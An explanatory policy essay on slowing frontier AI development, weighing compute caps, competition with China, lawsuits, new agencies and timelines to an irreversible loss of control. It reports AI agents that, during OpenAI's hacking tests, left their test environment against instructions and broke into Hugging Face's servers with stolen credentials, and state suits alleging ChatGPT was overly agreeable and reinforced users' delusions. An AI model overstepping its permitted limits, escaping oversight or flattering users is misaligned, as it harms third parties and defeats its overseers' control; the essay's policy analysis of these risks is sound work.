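All these estimates come from the AI Futures Project, which favors the cap, and they don't all refer to the same milestone. The estimates for the 60–90-day wait also assume that it applies to every small improvement, which Lifland calls generous. Still, the cap's estimated effect is more than twice the wait's, so the cap would slow development more even if the estimates were off by a good deal. elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, would ideally combine the two measures, because a cap slows research immediately while a wait does more in the long run.

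#### Whether companies could cheat

A company whose capability research is capped would have a strong incentive to disguise that research as something else. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) concede that their basic method of disclosure isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, but they argue that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of a company's total computing power, a 15% cap would still limit capability research, but the company could use as much as 21%, or 40% more than the law allows.

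The line between safety and capability research is blurry too, since a model that follows instructions better is both safer and more useful. In August, Lifland and colleagues suggested a rule that avoids this problem. Companies would have to spend perhaps 70% of their computing power on customers and 25% on research whose code and results they publish, with few exceptions. Nobody would need to decide whether the published work was about safety, because a company gains little from capability research that it has to share with its rivals. That would leave 5% for secret research, a tighter limit than the 15% the group proposed in November.

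Amodei objects that a cap gives companies no reason to make their models safer. A rule that responds to risk is better in principle, and in August Lifland and colleagues also considered such a rule the ideal, with independent assessors enforcing a maximum permitted risk. But risk is hard to measure. Anthropic gave up its own thresholds partly because its tests couldn't show whether a model had crossed one. A regulator would face the same ambiguous results and would have to defend its decisions against companies' lawyers. Counting chip-hours is crude, but it is far easier to do and to defend in court.

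#### What slowing costs

Slowing AI also delays its benefits, and people who died during a year's delay would gain nothing from it. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. Delay matters to him personally because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how much it reduces the risk. Suppose AI would bring large benefits every year for 50 years, unless a catastrophe prevented all of them. A one-year delay would lose about 2% of the total, so it would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of catastrophe by more than about two percentage points. Amodei's phrase "greatly reduce" implies a much larger reduction than that. Someone who puts the whole risk at 1% should oppose the delay, even if it would eliminate the risk.

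A cap on research also offsets some of the loss from slower progress, because it leaves more computing power for customers to use existing AI. But that computing power may be better used for safety research. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. If the risk of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, moving computing power from customers to safety research early on reduces the risk to 51%. If it is 25%, the same policy reduces it to 14%. Cutting capability research as well lowers the risk by at most one more percentage point.

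In Gan's model, most of the safety comes from doing more safety research, and slowing down adds very little. This result depends on how quickly extra computing power produces safety knowledge, which nobody has measured. If safety research mainly needs time for people to think and check their conclusions, slowing down would matter much more. But the model shows that a cap alone is a poor policy if companies use what they save to serve more customers.

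Some other ways to slow AI development are probably worse. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* finds significant drawbacks in taxes on tokens, bans on new data centers and six-month pauses in training. It recommends a hard cap on the computing power a company uses for internal research, and a tax that rises as the company uses more.

### China and the case for an international agreement

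Chinese companies would not have to obey an American cap. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so a year's delay could erase the lead. This is one of his main reasons for rejecting a pause.

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, a study for the research organization Forethought, Parrack (2026) replies that America's real advantage is its computing power, which is about nine times China's. A leading American company has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart, which Parrack thinks makes its research about 1.9 times as fast at equal ability. The American company could therefore give up some of its lead to work on safety, then match China's research speed with a fraction of its chips.

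Even if American and Chinese models were equally good, America could run about nine times as many. Parrack calculates that if China put half its computing power into research and an American company matched that research with a small fraction of its own, America would have about 17 times as much computing power as China left for everything else, including defense.

Slowing down might also set American companies back less than it seems. OpenAI has lost weeks or months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a canceled release, and a steadier pace might have avoided some of these delays. A lead is also of little use if China can steal it, and companies could use the extra time to improve their security. Lifland and colleagues add that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have less capable models to learn from and worse methods to steal.

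Parrack's reply works better for a mild slowdown than for the 15% cap. Under the cap, an American company with 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese rival could spend 15% of it on capability research, which equals about 53% of the rival's total computing power. If the rival spent half its computing power on research, the two would be about level. If the rival spent two-thirds, the American company would have about a fifth less than the rival for research. A 15% cap would therefore remove roughly all of the American advantage in computing power for research, and America would have to rely on its existing lead and its larger number of chips for other work.

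Parrack considers three ways the argument could fail. One is that China might pool its chips in a single national project while American companies stayed separate. If five American companies shared nine units of computing power equally, each would have 1.8 units, less than twice as much as a Chinese project with one unit. Under a 15% cap, each could use 0.27 units for capability research. The capped companies would need to work together to keep up, which competition law might prevent.

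Export controls might also fail, and the nine-to-one advantage would shrink if China could buy or make more advanced chips. Amodei therefore wants stricter controls together with pacing. Mowshowitz reports that he supports three bills on export controls: Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security.

America might also lose its lead by accident, perhaps because nobody noticed a Chinese breakthrough in time. Spare computing power would help America recover only if the government could lift the cap quickly. An agency could do that in days if the law allowed it, but if Congress wrote the percentage into a statute, raising it might take as long as passing the original law.

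#### Why domestic slowing may not be enough

Lifland thinks the more basic problem is that a year isn't long enough. He doesn't think researchers are a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI's help, and he expects that making the risk very small would take many years. America's lead is much shorter than that, so China would have to slow down too. Larsen and Dean likewise say that the year their cap might gain is most likely too little to prevent an AI takeover, and that governments should use it to work toward a more durable agreement.

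The AI Futures Project proposes one such agreement, Plan A, in its scenario *AI 2040*. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, proposes another, Plan S. Lifland thinks America should pause AI research as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China is determined to race anyway, Lifland thinks America should resume as slowly as it can without losing and try to slow China down.

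Amodei also wants coordination with China, but he gives it much less weight and thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small". He and Lifland differ mainly over how long alignment will take to solve. An American law with strong export controls might be enough if it takes a year or two, but if it takes ten, American law can only prepare the way for a treaty. Neither has much evidence on this, since nobody has aligned a superintelligent system.

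An agreement would also need a way to detect cheating. Computing power is the most promising thing to inspect, because inspectors can measure it and only a few companies have enough of it, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). Data centers for frontier AI are also large and hard to hide. But it is much harder to check that a foreign data center is serving customers rather than training a new model than it is to count its chips, and some of the technology needed for that check doesn't exist yet.

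### Whether a law could take effect in time

The estimate of a year's delay assumes that the cap starts in January 2027, the month the new Congress meets. Under the AI Futures forecasts, even a law that moved as fast as SB 53 might arrive just after the superhuman AI researcher it was meant to delay. An early start would require the companies to act on their own or the president to use existing powers.

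Lifland and colleagues argued in August that the US government could require companies to slow down almost immediately. The simplest order would be to use all their computing power to serve customers until the government had something better ready. A commenter on the AI Futures Project blog replied that no existing statute mentions caps on capability or how companies divide their computing power, and that passing a new one would take too long.

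The order against Anthropic in June suggests that an administration may act without clear legal authority. But that order lasted 18 days, which did not give companies time to sue. A long slowdown would give them time, and it would also require a president who wanted it.

Larsen and Dean therefore want companies to begin the audited disclosures voluntarily. Each company could then show its rivals that it was slowing down, and lawmakers could later make a working system compulsory instead of designing one from scratch. This asks much less of a company than stopping alone, because disclosure by itself doesn't slow anyone down. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, expects governments to try pacing soon in any case, perhaps after further accidents, and warns that they will adopt a flawed version if nobody has worked out a better one.

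## The view that ordinary regulation is still the right tool

Alexander Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, thinks governments should regulate AI like any other technology, according to Farrar (2026), in *Harvard Expert*. People hold this view for different reasons. Some expect AI to change the world slowly. Others want the law to deal with the harms AI already causes, regardless of when AGI arrives. And some are worried about what is coming but think rushed rules will be bad.

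### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor expect organizations to adopt AI slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they propose resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it, as the main policy for dealing with catastrophic risks. They also warn that drastic measures to control superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be normal. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they explain that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

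Resilience consists of many modest protections in the places where AI could do damage. Governments could guard against hacking by paying people who find and report software flaws, and by using AI to test the defenses of schools, hospitals and power grids. They could guard against biological weapons by screening orders for synthetic biology products and tracking dangerous materials. These protections work just as well against an attacker who uses a foreign model, or no AI at all.

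In 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson accepted Narayanan and Kapoor's account of AI and jobs but rejected their view of the dangers. He thought AI's abilities in hacking and biology justified "extraordinary" regulation that could stop companies from selling their products. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that spring in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*. They acknowledge that slow adoption offers no protection against these dangers, because a criminal can use a new model without first reorganizing a company. Their case for resilience depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new ability, so it could hold even if they are wrong about the pace of change.

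They consider an intervention more extraordinary the more of these features it has:

- It responds to harm that people expect rather than harm that has happened.
- It restricts people who aren't directly responsible for the harm.
- It bypasses the normal process of making law.

The export order against Anthropic, which came shortly afterwards, had all three.

Their main objection is that such measures wouldn't work for long. Governments could limit the spread of nuclear weapons, at enormous cost, because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no equivalent, since the techniques are well known and models that anyone can download are only months behind the best closed ones. Keeping a dangerous model off the market would therefore gain only a few months. A longer delay would require restricting downloadable models too, and perhaps what researchers may publish. The United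 States once restricted encryption software in a similar way, and even opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations undid most of those restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking.

Narayanan and Kapoor did not think the hacking skills of the 2026 models changed this. Programmers have long had automated tools that find flaws on a scale no person could match. Anyone can download these tools, yet they have mostly helped defenders, who have better access to their own systems than attackers do. The comparison is limited, however, because these tools don't go on to steal a password, break into a company and look for the next target, which is roughly what OpenAI's agents did in July, after the essay came out.

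*AI is Not Normal Technology* rejects the view that AI is a normal technology but argues that the policies based on that view may still be right, because slowing down defenders is especially dangerous when adversaries are speeding up.

The policy's greatest weakness, which Narayanan and Kapoor admit, is that while the president can restrict a model with one order, resilience needs Congress to provide money, agencies to cooperate, and thousands of hospitals and schools to improve their security. The federal government is bad at this kind of work. The two had seen no concrete federal action even on transparency and auditing, which people on both sides of the argument support. Narayanan and Kapoor think a government that neglects resilience will eventually have to take extraordinary measures anyway, which will cost more and work less well.

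### Harms that are already here

When Romero told his reader there was still time for regulation, he was thinking mostly of misinformation, bias, privacy and the concentration of power. A person who loses a job offer to a biased hiring program needs a remedy now, whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2080. Some people who share Romero's priorities also distrust talk of catastrophe. Barrett (2026), in *Making Sense of AI Dread?*, calls such talk misdirection by chief executives, who speak as though they were passive witnesses to a danger someone else should prevent.

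Governments can often use existing laws to deal with present harms. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025) reports that a bipartisan group of 36 state attorneys general urged Congress in November 2025 not to block state AI laws. The group argued that states must be free to use existing laws as well as write new ones.

In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* accuses the company and Sam Altman of marketing ChatGPT to the public, including children, while concealing serious risks. On October 14, eight more states filed separate but coordinated suits. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable, and that the chatbot has reinforced users' delusions, given dangerous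 medical advice and encouraged some people to hurt themselves or others. OpenAI replied that it has parental controls and other protections for young users, and that it wants to work with states on industry-wide policies.

These suits are based on consumer protection law, which forbids any company to mislead customers about its product. But some of the demands go well beyond that. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that they would restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values. That resembles what Amodei wants from a new federal law, except that a state judge would decide what counts as proof.

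### The Hugging Face break-in

California sued over a different kind of harm. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well experimental models could hack. According to KQED, it had told them to hack but not to leave the test environment or break into another company. The models did both, using stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw to get into Hugging Face's servers. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. Hugging Face detected the intruders and shut them out by itself, days before OpenAI traced the attack to its own tests.

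The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* reports that a coalition of 15 states demanded transparency from OpenAI. Alabama opened an investigation in August. California announced its own in September and filed suit on November 16, about four months after the break-in.

The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI deliberately removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous, tested them in a flawed environment, and in the weeks before the attack missed or ignored signs that agents had already escaped. OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Barmann (2026) reports in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* that Attorney General Rob Bonta compared AI with cars and toys, and said a company needs proper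 safeguards before it makes or tests anything dangerous, however new the technology is.

OpenAI responded that Bonta had singled it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. It said it had published detailed reports since the attack and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

The break-in partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view, because the target's own defenses stopped it. But Bonta objects to relying on such defenses, arguing in his complaint that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from AI companies' unsafe experiments. His suit also meets most of Narayanan and Kapoor's criteria for an ordinary measure, since the harm had already happened, he wants to restrain the company that allegedly caused it, and a court will decide.

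### What a lawsuit can and cannot prevent

Four months is much less time than it takes to pass a law. Bonta didn't need a new law because he is suing under the state's Unfair Competition Law and the law of public nuisance, which traditionally covers things like a factory polluting a river. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change how it develops models and to give up any profits from the practices he objects to. If he wins, the order could cover models OpenAI hasn't released, which most AI rules don't cover.

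A lawsuit can also uncover information. Bonta says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public material, blog posts and redacted messages. In a lawsuit, a judge can order a company to hand over documents and punish it if it refuses.

But filing a suit doesn't stop anything, and winning one can take years. States sued Meta over children's safety in 2023, and the company settled in August 2026 for $18 billion, as Levy (2026) reports in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*. If California's case takes about as long, it will end around late 2029. A judge can issue a temporary order sooner, but without having heard all the evidence.

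The threat of a suit may work faster. In August OpenAI said it would slow the development of its models while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). California hadn't sued yet, though other states were already asking questions. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public and had just suffered an embarrassing failure, so it is hard to say how much the states influenced the decision.

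Even a company that is certain to be sued has too little incentive to prevent the worst disasters. Suppose an experiment has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, so society should want the company to spend up to that much to remove the risk. But a company worth $1 trillion can't lose more than $1 trillion, so its own expected loss is at most $10 billion, which gives it only a tenth of the incentive it should have. If the disaster killed everyone, nobody would be left to sue, and the company would face no liability at all.

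### Regulatory debt

In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (2026), Asad Ramzanali and Anna Lenhart object to relying on old laws for new purposes. They borrow the software idea of "technical debt," the programmer Ward Cunningham's 1992 term for the shortcuts programmers take on a deadline. A working product today may be worth some messy code, but each new feature then takes more work to add, until the team has to stop and rebuild.

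Regulatory debt builds up when a government governs a new technology with laws written for other purposes and industries. The paper's examples include the export order against Anthropic. By the paper's definition, California's suit also adds to the debt, because nuisance law has no standard for testing an AI agent. Judges may have to invent their own standards, which may differ from one case to the next.

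Much of the debt is older than today's AI. Companies train models on data from the web, social media and data brokers, run them on cloud services, and sell them through search engines and app stores. Ramzanali and Lenhart argue that the United States never properly regulated those markets. A law covering only a few companies' most dangerous models would therefore leave out most of what worried Romero, including privacy and the concentration of power.

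They want Congress to create an expert agency that would enforce rules on safety testing and transparency, encourage competition, and protect data from surveillance and theft. They don't think an industry body like FINRA could do this by itself. FINRA enforces federal securities laws that Congress has developed over nearly a century. AI has no such body of law, so an AI version would have little to enforce except the industry's own standards.

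Their argument could become an excuse for waiting until Congress can fix everything at once, though they don't intend that and accept that rules for just the frontier companies may be necessary now. Many more companies would oppose an agency that also handled competition and privacy than one that only tested models, and Congress might take much longer to agree on the broader one. Mark Zuckerberg reportedly told President Trump that even a narrower national AI regulator was a flawed idea.

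### A security agency and a commission

Martijn Rasser makes a narrower proposal. He wants Congress to set up an agency with its own emergency powers to review the security risks of frontier models. He thinks the June order resulted from the lack of such an agency. The government had no trusted way to check a claim about a model and no proportionate remedy, so it used a power that took two models away from everyone.

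The usual objection is that AI companies would come to control such an agency, or that politicians would misuse it. Rasser replies that this has already happened without an agency, because the order followed a private warning from one company about another's product. The Pentagon had also been feuding publicly with Anthropic since March, which made it easy to suspect retaliation. He would add safeguards against industry influence, apply the same process to every developer, and eventually have allied countries accept one another's reviews.

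Protecting the agency from the White House is harder. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2026) would like a five-member AI commission independent of the president, but concedes in *The AI Regulatory Commission* that recent Supreme Court decisions probably prevent Congress from creating one. The president could publicly promise not to fire members without good reason, though nobody could enforce the promise. An agency might therefore make decisions more carefully than a commerce secretary does and still do what the president wants.

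Zoë Baird would start with a commission to work out the government's role. She wants it to include members of Congress, former officials, AI developers, independent experts and representatives of the public. It would decide what the government needs to be able to do, what developers and users of AI are responsible for, who should share information with whom, and which international agreements are most urgent.

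Baird's best precedent comes from the response to the September 11 attacks. In April 2002, the Markle Foundation, which she then ran, convened a task force on how intelligence agencies share information. It produced a detailed plan within six months, and agencies began to carry it out before Congress had passed anything. But the official 9/11 Commission took about another 20 months to include the plan in its findings. A commission can give quick advice, but lawmakers may still take years to act on it, even after a major attack. Baird would therefore require government safety reviews and independent reviewers inside AI companies immediately, without waiting for the report.

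### If change is sudden

The strongest objection to all these proposals is that the institutions may not exist when people need them. The Obama administration proposed the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which Sunstein mentions as the most recent product of a sustained effort to design a new agency, in June 2009. Congress created it in July 2010, and it opened a year later. An AI agency proposed in January 2027 and built at the same speed would open in February 2029, but the AI Futures forecasters expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

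Regulators could fall behind even if AGI arrives late. If AI improves steadily, an agency that opens in 2029 can learn from each new model and correct its own mistakes. But if an intelligence explosion compresses many years of progress into one, an agency that needs a year to write a rule will fall behind, whether the explosion happens in 2028 or 2045. Efforts to build resilience could fall behind too, because hospitals, for example, can't replace their computer systems every few weeks.

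Supporters of ordinary regulation can reply that a government can only act fast with what it already has, as it did in June. An agency with its own testers might have found out within days whether Amazon's discovery was serious, and asked for a better filter instead of a license.

Reporting duties help for the same reason, because a government can't respond to an incident it hasn't heard about. But they have to cover the right things. California already makes the largest developers report critical safety incidents, yet Bonta says he still can't get a full account of OpenAI's. An Illinois law will soon go further by requiring frontier developers to hire independent auditors.

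Congressional staff trained in AI may be the most useful preparation, since they can advise on any law or emergency. Someone hired next spring could help write a law in 2028, or tell a senator during an emergency which of two companies was exaggerating. Congress has few people who understand AI well, and Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* describes how briefings paid for by AI companies fill the gap. Many of the best-qualified people already work for those companies.

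This reply is convincing if the sudden change comes in the 2030s. If it comes in 2027, a new agency won't be ready, and the government will have to use its existing emergency powers, the incident reports that states require, and the Commerce Department's testing center. Baird points out that the center belongs to an institute that sets standards by consensus and can't regulate. But the center already exists, so giving it more staff and a legal right to see unreleased models would probably help sooner than creating a new agency.

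## When regulation would come too late, and how to act without knowing the date

An AI agency that opened in 2029 would be useless if people could no longer steer AI by then. Sam Altman seems to think that point has already passed. In June 2025 he wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." In the field, "takeoff" means the moment AI begins to improve itself (Kahn, 2025, *Past the event horizon?*). In July 2026 Altman said on a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*). The singularity usually means the point at which AI overtakes people and technological progress becomes impossible to predict.

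But Altman doesn't appear to think that regulation is too late. In his essay, he asks society to decide on "broad bounds" for how people use AI, which would be pointless if nobody could steer events any more. He also writes that "the singularity happens bit by bit", and calls researchers' use of AI to build better AI a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement. His event horizon is the start of a long process, and laws could still affect most of it.

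Hassabis says humanity is in the "foothills of the singularity". He acknowledged in Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) that he had chosen provocative words to make governments and economists prepare. In that May interview, he expected AGI around 2030, possibly 2029. By October, according to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), he expected it in two to three years, which means between late 2028 and late 2029.

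Critics consider the talk of a singularity empty. Marcus, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, complains that nobody announcing it has defined it, and points out that companies can still switch their systems off. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the agents in the Hugging Face break-in were pursuing a task people had given them, and that OpenAI was able to shut them down. The University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026) objects that AI can't yet learn as it goes or make itself smarter, though the newest models have since improved with practice at a board game.

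An off switch helps only if somebody knows when to use it. Hugging Face shut the agents out days before OpenAI traced the attack to its own tests. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who compares the singularity to falling into a black hole, because someone who crosses the event horizon notices no change. Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* reports that the neuroscientist Anil Seth thinks people will recognize the singularity only in hindsight. If Bostrom and Seth are right, lawmakers won't recognize the point of no return when it comes, so they have to work out beforehand what could make a loss of control permanent.

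### Christiano's estimate

Paul Christiano has given one of the most specific warnings. He heads the Alignment Research Center, formerly led AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute, and recently joined OpenAI's board, though he was speaking for himself. According to Patel (2026, *Paul Christiano*), he sees a one-in-three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will arrive within a year if nobody slows down. He puts the risk of an AI takeover in that year closer to 10% than 1%, and well above 10% if developers go ahead at full speed.

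Christiano expects people will need to slow down partway through an intelligence explosion, but fears that by then they won't be able to. A company that sees its model going wrong can stop and fix it if nobody else has the model. If China has stolen the model or the methods behind it, stopping only lets China go ahead. He therefore thinks companies should pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets.

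He also doubts that anyone's risk assessment is good enough to notice trouble in time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes him as saying it is urgent to find out whether such AI is three, six or twelve months away. The answer would matter a great deal to an official who could send a letter tomorrow but little to a legislature, since even California's SB 53 took a year.

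Model theft is a realistic worry. Harjas (2026) recounts in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* that in July the cybersecurity startup Hacktron broke into OpenAI by taking over two employee accounts. That falls short of copying a model, but a government's hackers could presumably go further than a startup. Harjas argues that the theft of a superhuman AI researcher would erase America's lead just when its companies needed to use that lead for safety.

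Stealing a model might not erase the whole advantage, because the thief would still need chips to run it. Based on Parrack's estimate of America's lead in chips, a leading American company could slow to roughly half speed without falling behind. But it couldn't stop altogether, which may be necessary if a model is dangerous.

### What cannot be undone

A model's parameters are a file, and once copies have spread, no court can be sure of recovering them all. It becomes too late to contain a model on the day its developer publishes the file or a thief takes it, so the deadline is different for each model. A licensing law that takes effect in 2029 can't recall a model stolen in 2027, but it can still cover the models of 2029. The screening of orders for synthetic biology products works regardless of who has the model.

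Economic dependence on AI grows gradually, driven more by how much people use it than by how capable it is. When the Commerce Department's order cut off Anthropic's models in June, Legion LegalTech called the harm "existential" within two weeks. Most of the economy could still manage without AI. If hospitals and banks come to rely on it as much as that company did, a government will find it very hard to switch a model off, though it could still tax AI companies or make them pay for damage.

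Dependence also lets companies threaten regulators. The Centre for Future Generations notes that large technology companies have repeatedly threatened to withdraw services from whole regions, and expects that AI companies might do so more often. A government can still act once its country depends on these services, if it is willing to accept more disruption.

Regulation would come too late once AI was beyond human control, because laws only work if people can enforce them. Christiano thinks this could happen within a year, but Marcus thinks superintelligence most likely won't arrive this decade.

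| What becomes irreversible | When | What it rules out | What could still work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of a dangerous model spread | The day of publication or theft, separately for each model | Recalling or licensing that model | Security rules for later models, limits on chips, better defenses |
| The economy depends on AI | Gradually, perhaps long after AGI | Cheap bans and shutdowns | Liability, taxes, safety standards |
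| AI escapes human control | Anywhere from 2027 to never | Anything people have to enforce | Probably nothing |

Regulation might do irreversible harm too. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, LessWrong user wolajacy (2026) argues that AI progress depends on investment momentum, which a pause would probably end. Investors would be hard to win back, and people might never develop superintelligence, an outcome wolajacy considers worse than a moderate existential risk.

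This is a reason to be careful about a long halt, but it is a much weaker objection to a cap on research that lets companies keep serving customers and earning revenue. Anthropic's shares also rose on the day it announced its six-week training delay, so investors don't pull out over every slowdown. Even if they did, other investors could fund AI companies again later, whereas nobody could undo an AI takeover.

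### Whether a law in force in January 2029 would be in time

A measure helps only if work on it starts early enough for it to take effect before its point of no return. Nobody knows when that point is, so we can only estimate the chance of being in time.

Suppose Congress starts work on a law in January 2027 and it takes effect 24 months later, in January 2029. New York's RAISE Act has a similar lead time. Suppose also that the point of no return is the arrival of AI more competent than any human expert. According to Patel, Ege Erdil puts the chance of that happening before 2029 at around 20%, and Daniel Kokotajlo puts it at more than 50%. The law would therefore have about an 80% chance of being in time by Erdil's estimate, and less than 50% by Kokotajlo's.

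Erdil put the risk at 10–20% over three years, so he might put the law's chances nearer 90%. Christiano gave odds for only one year. If the risk stayed at one in three in each later year, the law would have about a 42% chance of being in time.

Patel reports that Erdil and Kokotajlo don't regard their disagreement as huge, and that both think the world needs a proper plan either way. The arithmetic supports them, because if Kokotajlo's odds gave the law a 45% chance of coming in time, it would still be worth a little over half as much as on Erdil's odds. That difference might change how much effort the law deserves, but it wouldn't make the law pointless.

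#### How a delay changes the odds

A law may also delay the point of no return. If the January 2029 law would otherwise come too late, it can delay that point only if companies slow down in anticipation. But if it comes in time and delays dangerous AI by a year, lawmakers have an extra year to pass the next law.

The table extends both men's odds to other dates, on the assumption that the monthly risk stays constant from late November 2026. Kokotajlo's figures are upper limits because he puts the chance before 2029 at more than 50%.

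| Law takes effect | In time on Erdil's odds | In time on Kokotajlo's odds |
|---|---|---|
| January 2028 | 89% | At most 70% |
| January 2029 | 80% | At most 50% |
| January 2030 | 72% | At most 36% |
| January 2030, after the 2029 law has caused a year's delay | 80% | At most 50% |

The last row matches the second because the delay in AI exactly offsets the law's later start. Delaying AI by a year improves a law's chance of being in time as much as finishing the law a year sooner. Someone with Kokotajlo's odds should also be willing to give up more to finish a law sooner, because moving it from January 2029 to January 2028 raises its chance of being in time by about 20 percentage points on his odds and only 9 on Erdil's.

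However, constant risk does not describe Kokotajlo's view well. He expects superintelligence in 2027, so if he is right, even a law that took effect in January 2028 would probably be too late. On his view, the measures most likely to help are those that could bind companies within months, such as an order under existing powers.

#### Why a one-in-three chance can be enough

A law with only a one-in-three chance of arriving in time is worth starting if arriving in time would justify more than three times the effort of trying. That effort is mostly staff time and political work, because companies don't have to comply until the law takes effect. Suppose AI would otherwise have a 10% chance of killing everyone, and a law that arrived in time would cut this to 9%. A one-in-three chance of arriving in time then lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point on average, which would save about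 1.1 million lives on average in a country of 340 million people.

If Congress can't manage every measure, it also has to consider what else it could do with the same effort. For example, a strict law might remove half of the risk but have only a one-in-three chance of being in time, while a modest reporting rule might remove a tenth of the risk and have a 90% chance of being in time. On average, the strict law would remove about 17% of the risk and the reporting rule would remove 9%. The strict law would be the better choice unless its chance of being in time fell below 18%.

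The philosopher Toby Ord makes a similar calculation about writing books in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*. A book takes about five years to have a real effect, and he sees a one-in-five chance that AI will transform the world before then. The book therefore keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have had, the same share as the law keeps on Erdil's odds. Ord once decided against writing another book because time seemed too short, but he now thinks he gave that argument too much weight.

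### Which timelines deserve the most effort

People who expect AGI late used to have a good reason not to prepare. Before ChatGPT, "short" timelines meant that advanced AI might arrive in 10 or 20 years, and people with "long" timelines saw no sign of it in the next 30. In *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short* (2025), Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, points out that forecasts by industry leaders and traditional skeptics now range from three to twenty years. The longest of these forecasts are about the length of what used to be called short timelines, and she concludes that governments should start preparing immediately.

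Toner's range leaves out many experts' forecasts. LEAP's median is 2050, even when counting only futures in which the panel agrees that AGI exists. But some preparations take so long that twenty years isn't much time. The EU will have needed more than seven years for its slowest AI duties, and Ord recalls that AI governance was barely a field when he first heard of it ten years ago.

Ord thinks people should plan for the whole range of dates. His own 80% interval for transformative AI runs from 3 years to 100, with a median of 2038. To show the risk of planning for a single date, he uses an earlier forecast by Kokotajlo, which gave AI as good as the top experts a 28% chance of arriving in the current presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. On those odds, a government that prepared only for the most likely term would have had about a two-in-three chance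 of being wrong.

Ord also doesn't accept uncertainty as an excuse for doing nothing. A mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year can't carry on as usual just because it probably won't. Waiting for certainty about AI would leave governments with only the bluntest measures, such as June's export order.

#### The case for working on 2035

People who plan for every date must still decide where their effort would do the most good. Campaigners and researchers use "leverage" to mean how much a given effort would achieve if AI arrived at a particular time. Many of them think leverage is highest if AI comes soon, because few people are prepared and the danger is greater.

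William MacAskill and Mia Taylor challenge this in Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), which compares futures in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. A later date gives people time to recruit, raise money and understand the problem better. It may also make the future more worth saving. Preventing an AI takeover achieves less if a few people then seize power or a war wrecks civilization.

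To put numbers on this, each of them estimated the chance that people who had avoided an AI takeover would also get past four further dangers. Taylor's estimates for 2027 were:

- 76% for avoiding an extreme concentration of power
- 97% for avoiding other catastrophes, such as war or a pandemic
- 57% for giving power to people with good enough values
- 50% for those people reasoning and cooperating well

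Multiplying these gives 0.21. Taylor's estimates for 2035 give 0.27, about 29% more, and MacAskill's give 54% more. By Taylor's figures, someone who could reduce the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario should work on the 2027 scenario instead only if they could reduce the risk there by more than about 1.3 points, or about 1.5 points by MacAskill's figures.

MacAskill and Taylor think experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well meet that condition. They think funders should plan for a date closer to 2035, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully in a year. For people trying to improve the future in other ways, such as by preventing coups, they suggest planning for around 2045, when the two writers think humanity is more likely to have kept control of AI.

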